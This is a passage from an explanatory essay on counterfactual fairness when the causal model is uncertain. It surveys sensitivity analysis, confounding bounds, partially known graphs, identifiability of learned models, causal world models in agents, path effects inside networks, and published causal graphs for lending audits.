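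In both experiments the fairness condition had to hold for only 95% of people. Some settings also used a δ of 0.5, which allows a person's prediction to move by more than ε half the time. Even a small ε doesn't protect someone near a cut-off. If the score is M + 2L + 6A and the cut-off is 36, the firm would reject the applicant, who scores 32 but might have scored 38.

The guarantee also covers only the models on the list. One of the paper's NIPS reviewers objected that a method for people who don't know the true model still needs a finite list of candidates, and asked where the list would come from.

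### How much hidden confounding it would take

An analyst can instead keep one graph and ask how wrong it would have to be to change the verdict. This approach, called sensitivity analysis, dates back at least to the mid-twentieth-century debate about smoking and lung cancer. Researchers worked out how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to explain the link, then asked whether a cause that strong was plausible.

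Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, apply this to counterfactual fairness:

1. Fit a causal model with independent background variables, and train a predictor that uses only those variables. It is counterfactually fair if the model is right.
2. Fit a second model with the same arrows, but let the background variables be correlated up to a chosen limit. The correlation stands for unrecorded common causes.
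3. Treat the second model as the truth, and use it to work out each person's details in another group.
4. Give those details to the predictor, and average the squared changes in its predictions.

The analyst repeats this for different limits. Someone who knows the field can then judge whether the correlation that would make the predictor unacceptably unfair is realistic.

In the law school data, with race as the protected variable, they varied the correlation between the background variables for earlier grades and test scores. Unfairness jumped at small correlations, grew slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and rose again at the extreme. They suspect that a small error in the model caused the jump and that numerical problems caused the final rise. They also used a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service to predict health from satisfaction with job, manager and organisation.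 With three background variables, unfairness may peak when some correlations are below their limits, so they searched for the worst combination. The results followed a similar pattern.

In both datasets, the predictor stayed less unfair than two ordinary predictors, one that used race as an input and one that didn't. The comparison is looser than it sounds because "unfairness" for the ordinary predictors meant the average squared distance from the fair predictor's outputs, rather than the change in their own predictions when race changes.

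The hiring example suggests that this kind of confounding affects path-specific scores more than full counterfactual ones. Suppose ambition raises both ratings and specialist experience, and accounts for half of the apparent effect of ratings on experience. An extra point of rating then adds 0.25 to experience instead of 0.5. The applicant would still have scored 38 in group 0, because the records fix the total difference in experience between the groups at 4, however we divide it among the causal paths. But the path-specific score, which corrects the rating and leaves the applicant's choice of posts unchanged, falls from 34 to 32. The records similarly determine the full counterfactual whenever noise is additive and the fitted equations are flexible enough, so some of the unfairness that Kilbertus and colleagues measured may come from limits on the equations they fitted.

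Their method also doesn't cover the case we started with, where group shares a hidden cause with the rating. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) allows for that. It divides the gap between two groups into a direct effect, an indirect effect, and a spurious effect from common causes. Hidden causes can distort all three.

The analyst sets a limit, Γ, on how strong the hidden causes can be. With two equally common groups, Γ = 2 means that a hidden trait can be between 2/3 and 4/3 times as common among a group's actual members as it would be if we assigned everyone to that group. Γ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding. For any Γ, Schröder and colleagues calculate the largest and smallest values each effect could have, and prove that these bounds can't be made narrower without further assumptions. They then train a predictor to keep even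 the worst-case values close to zero.

They tested it on simulated data with hidden confounding of the direct effect:

| Predictor | Range for the direct effect | Range for the indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.06 to 0.14 | -0.25 to -0.14 |
| Trained to be fair, ignoring hidden causes | 0.05 to 0.06 | -0.04 to -0.02 |
| Trained to be fair, allowing for hidden causes | 0.00 to 0.01 | -0.02 to -0.01 |

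These are averages over five runs. The direct effect of the middle predictor varied by about 0.05 between runs, so its disadvantage is less certain than it looks in the table. The bounds contained the true effects only when Γ was large enough, and outside a simulation nobody knows how large Γ needs to be.

Schröder and colleagues also predicted sentences for drug offences from a survey of American prisoners. An ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while theirs predicted similar lengths for both groups. We could have checked this similarity without a causal model, because the three effects combine to give the average gap between the groups, which is zero if all three are zero. The causal analysis adds some assurance that a penalty along one path isn't offset by an advantage along another.

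### Predicting from what every graph agrees on

An analyst with no graph can try to learn one from data. Causal discovery programs do this by looking for variables that are statistically independent, sometimes after holding other variables fixed. Different graphs often imply the same independences, so the result is usually a set of graphs.

In the earlier example, race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects the type of car a person buys. In data from this model, race doesn't help predict salary once we know education, and education doesn't help predict the car once we know salary. Four graphs imply exactly these patterns. Each starts at a different variable, and its arrows run outwards along the chain. Race affects every other variable in the graph that starts at race, and none in the other three.

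An analyst can still find some mistakes in a causal graph by checking it against the data. If the analyst believes that the car affects salary and that race affects salary through education, the graph implies that cars and education are unrelated, but the two would be related in the records.

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, sort variables by whether they are descendants of the protected variable in every remaining graph, in none, or in only some. Their strict method predicts only from variables that are descendants in none of the graphs. Their relaxed method also uses those that are descendants in only some. In the car example, the strict method has no variables to use, and the relaxed method uses education, salary and car, all of which race actually affects.

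The uncertainty disappears if we also assume that no other variable in the graph causes the protected one. Only the graph that starts at race then remains, so education, salary and car are all descendants of race. Zuo and colleagues prove more generally that, under this assumption, every variable is a descendant of the protected one either in all the remaining graphs or in none.

They simulated 100 random linear models for each of four sizes. These are the results for ten variables, where unfairness is the average change in a prediction when the protected variable changes:

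| Predictor | Unfairness | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.288 | 0.621 |
| All except the protected variable | 0.200 | 0.637 |
| Relaxed method | 0.023 | 1.031 |
| Non-descendants in the true graph | 0 | 1.065 |
| Strict method | 0 | 1.137 |

In these simulations, fairness substantially reduced prediction accuracy, and not knowing the graph reduced it slightly further. Zuo and colleagues derived the set of possible graphs from the true one, so the table doesn't reflect the mistakes a causal discovery algorithm would make with real data.

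They also predicted the maths grades of 395 students, with sex as the protected variable. In the learned graphs, sex affected weekday and weekend alcohol consumption, going out, and study time. A model that left these out had a typical error of 3.509, only slightly above the 3.482 of a model that used everything but sex. Measured unfairness fell from 0.250 to 0, but this is weak evidence of fairness because they computed the counterfactuals from one of the graphs that the same procedure had learned.

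If its assumptions hold, this approach keeps more of the original guarantee than the others. Fairness is exact, applies to every person, and doesn't depend on the equations, so it doesn't matter that the two rating equations fit the same records.

However, Zuo and colleagues make the strong assumption that no variables share a hidden cause. In the hiring data, group and rating are related. If nothing causes group and there are no hidden common causes, group must affect the rating, so the method would treat the arrow we doubted as certain. It would also leave the firm with nothing to base a score on, since group affects both rating and experience.

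*Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (Wasif, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) avoids causal graphs. It considers a bank, an employer and a credit bureau that train a lending model together without pooling their records. Each institution tests whether a blurred version of the protected variable improves the prediction of one of its features from the others. The tests produce a list of features that the protected variable may affect, and a policy determines which of these are acceptable. Training penalises the model if changing the protected variable alters a decision in ways the policy forbids.

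Wasif and colleagues say that the screening doesn't identify causes. A hidden common cause, such as the region in our example, would make group useful for predicting the rating even if group had no effect on it. They found up to 98% fewer changed decisions than with strong alternatives, which is good evidence that decisions are stable when someone edits the permitted features. It doesn't establish what would have happened to a real borrower.

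### Models that fit perfectly and disagree

Newer methods use neural networks for the equations of a causal model. Each network takes a variable's direct causes and some random noise, and learns to produce values with the same distribution as the data. Researchers then use the trained networks to carry out the three steps of computing a counterfactual.

*Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) shows that data may not determine counterfactuals even if the graph is right and there are no hidden common causes. In its example, T is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the noise U is uniform between 0 and 1. When T = 1, Y equals U. When T = 0, one model sets Y to U - 1 and the other sets it to -U, so in both models Y is uniform between -1 and 0. For a person with T = 0 and Y = -0.3, U must be 0.7 under the first model, so Y would have been 0.7 if T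 had been 1. Under the second model, U must be 0.3, so Y would have been 0.3.

This is the same ambiguity as with the two rating equations. Training rewards a network for matching the data, and both models match it perfectly, so a larger network or more records wouldn't help. The answer could depend on something as arbitrary as how the programmer set up the network.

The data can determine the counterfactuals if we add the assumption that each outcome depends on its direct causes and a single noise term, and always rises with the noise, whatever the values of those causes. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that, under some further technical conditions, all models of this kind that fit the data give the same counterfactuals. In effect, people keep their rank when their group changes. If someone's rating is higher than 80% of those in group 1, then had they been in group 0, their rating would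 have been higher than 80% of those in group 0. The assumption therefore rules out an employer who rewards outspokenness in one group and punishes it in the other, which is a kind of discrimination people worry about.

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that data cannot generally determine the counterfactuals when an outcome depends on several noise terms. They suggest estimating how wrong a learned model's counterfactuals could be, since a small enough error may not matter in practice. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) sorts earlier solutions into those that restrict the causal graph and those that restrict the equations. Both kinds of restriction have to come from outside the data.

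### World models inside capable agents

A capable AI agent may learn a causal model of its surroundings without anyone asking it to. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Richens and Everitt studied agents that must keep making good decisions after someone intervenes on the variables that affect their utility. They proved that an observer who saw an optimal agent's decisions under enough of these interventions could work out the causal graph and probabilities of those variables. The result holds approximately for nearly optimal agents.

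Richens and colleagues extended this in 2025 to agents that pursue goals over many steps. They showed how to use only the agent's choices to estimate the probability that each action leads to each result. The estimates become more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent achieves them more reliably.

One might hope to use an agent's own model to enforce a constraint such as "don't gain clicks by changing users' opinions". The theorems don't make this possible, for three reasons:

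- They describe the world in variables that the researchers chose, and recover the model from the agent's behaviour. They don't locate those variables inside the agent. A recommender might track how likely a user is to click on each kind of post and have nothing that corresponds neatly to an opinion.
- The 2024 theorem covers only variables that matter to the agent's utility. A system that predicts ratings accurately has no need to represent whether they were fair.
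- The recovered model gives the results of interventions, not counterfactuals about one person. The two rating equations predict the same results for every intervention, so an optimal agent could behave identically under either.

### Paths inside a neural network

We know all the equations in a neural network. Each unit computes its value from earlier units, so we can treat the network as a structural causal model and intervene on any unit.

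The problem of the rating that had to be both 12 and 8 then disappears. We can run a network on both inputs, save every unit's values, and run it a third time, sending the values from one input along some connections and the values from the other along the rest. This gives an exact path-specific effect, and anyone with the network can repeat the calculation.

However, the units have no agreed meaning. Suppose two small networks both compute M + 2L, each by adding two units, P and Q:

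| Network | Unit P | Unit Q | Change through P | Change through Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | M | 2L | 4 | 8 |
| Two | M + L | L | 8 | 4 |

The last two columns show what happens when the applicant's details change from M = 8 and L = 9 to M = 12 and L = 13. Both networks' scores rise from 26 to 38, and the networks agree on every other applicant. If an auditor decided that P represented the rating and capped the influence through P at 5 points, the first network would pass and the second would fail. The firm could pass the audit by rewriting the network without changing any decisions.

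Real networks have far more units, so researchers usually have to look for a pattern across many of them that seems to represent something like race, as Tripathy and Buckmann did. Such a pattern is evidence about a model that an interface test can't provide. But the network's paths begin at its inputs, so even a perfect map of them wouldn't include anything the earlier employer did.

### Losses compared with noninterference

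The proof about the German wage tax covered every input the program could receive. A proof of counterfactual fairness can be just as general when there is one causal model. Most of the methods for uncertain models lack this generality. The multi-model method allows exceptions for 5% of people, and Schröder and colleagues limit average effects, which can be zero even when individuals gain and lose. The strict method of Zuo and colleagues still covers everyone, but it discards most of the information.

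The second thing we lose is a test that somebody can run. No measurement of the applicant could show whether 38 or 30 is right. The experiments in this section all measured fairness against a model that the researchers had written or fitted. Simulations can show that a method works when its assumptions hold, but a bank can't use them to find out whether the assumptions hold for its own customers.

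Third, the fairness verdict loses its independence from the designer's beliefs about society, some of which the designer may find convenient. With a cut-off of 30, the applicant's rejection is unfair if group affects the rating or the choice of posts, and fair if it affects neither. The firm's records can't rule out that it affects neither.

Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose that lenders publish their causal graph in advance, marked with permitted and forbidden paths. Each decision would come with a signed record identifying the graph, so a lender couldn't switch to a more flattering one after a complaint. They tested this on simulated loan applicants with overall characteristics matched to Palestinian banking statistics. They measure harm as the share of applicants whose decision changes when their sex changes along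 the forbidden paths only.

In a version of the data with direct discrimination against women, this share was 43.0% under the correct graph. Adding an incorrect arrow barely changed it (44.5%). Leaving out the direct arrow from sex to the decision reduced it to 1.2%, below their 5% threshold for compliance. Kareem and Çeliktaş also found that the correct graph still showed a violation under fairly strong hidden confounding, but that check doesn't help an auditor who starts from the wrong graph.

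Two experts who drew the graph separately agreed well on which arrows to include (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement) and slightly less well on which to permit (0.74). Publishing the graph would let outsiders dispute a missing arrow, but they would need some reason to suspect that one was missing. Here the system's approval rates, 45.0% for men and 16.3% for women, would have given them a reason.
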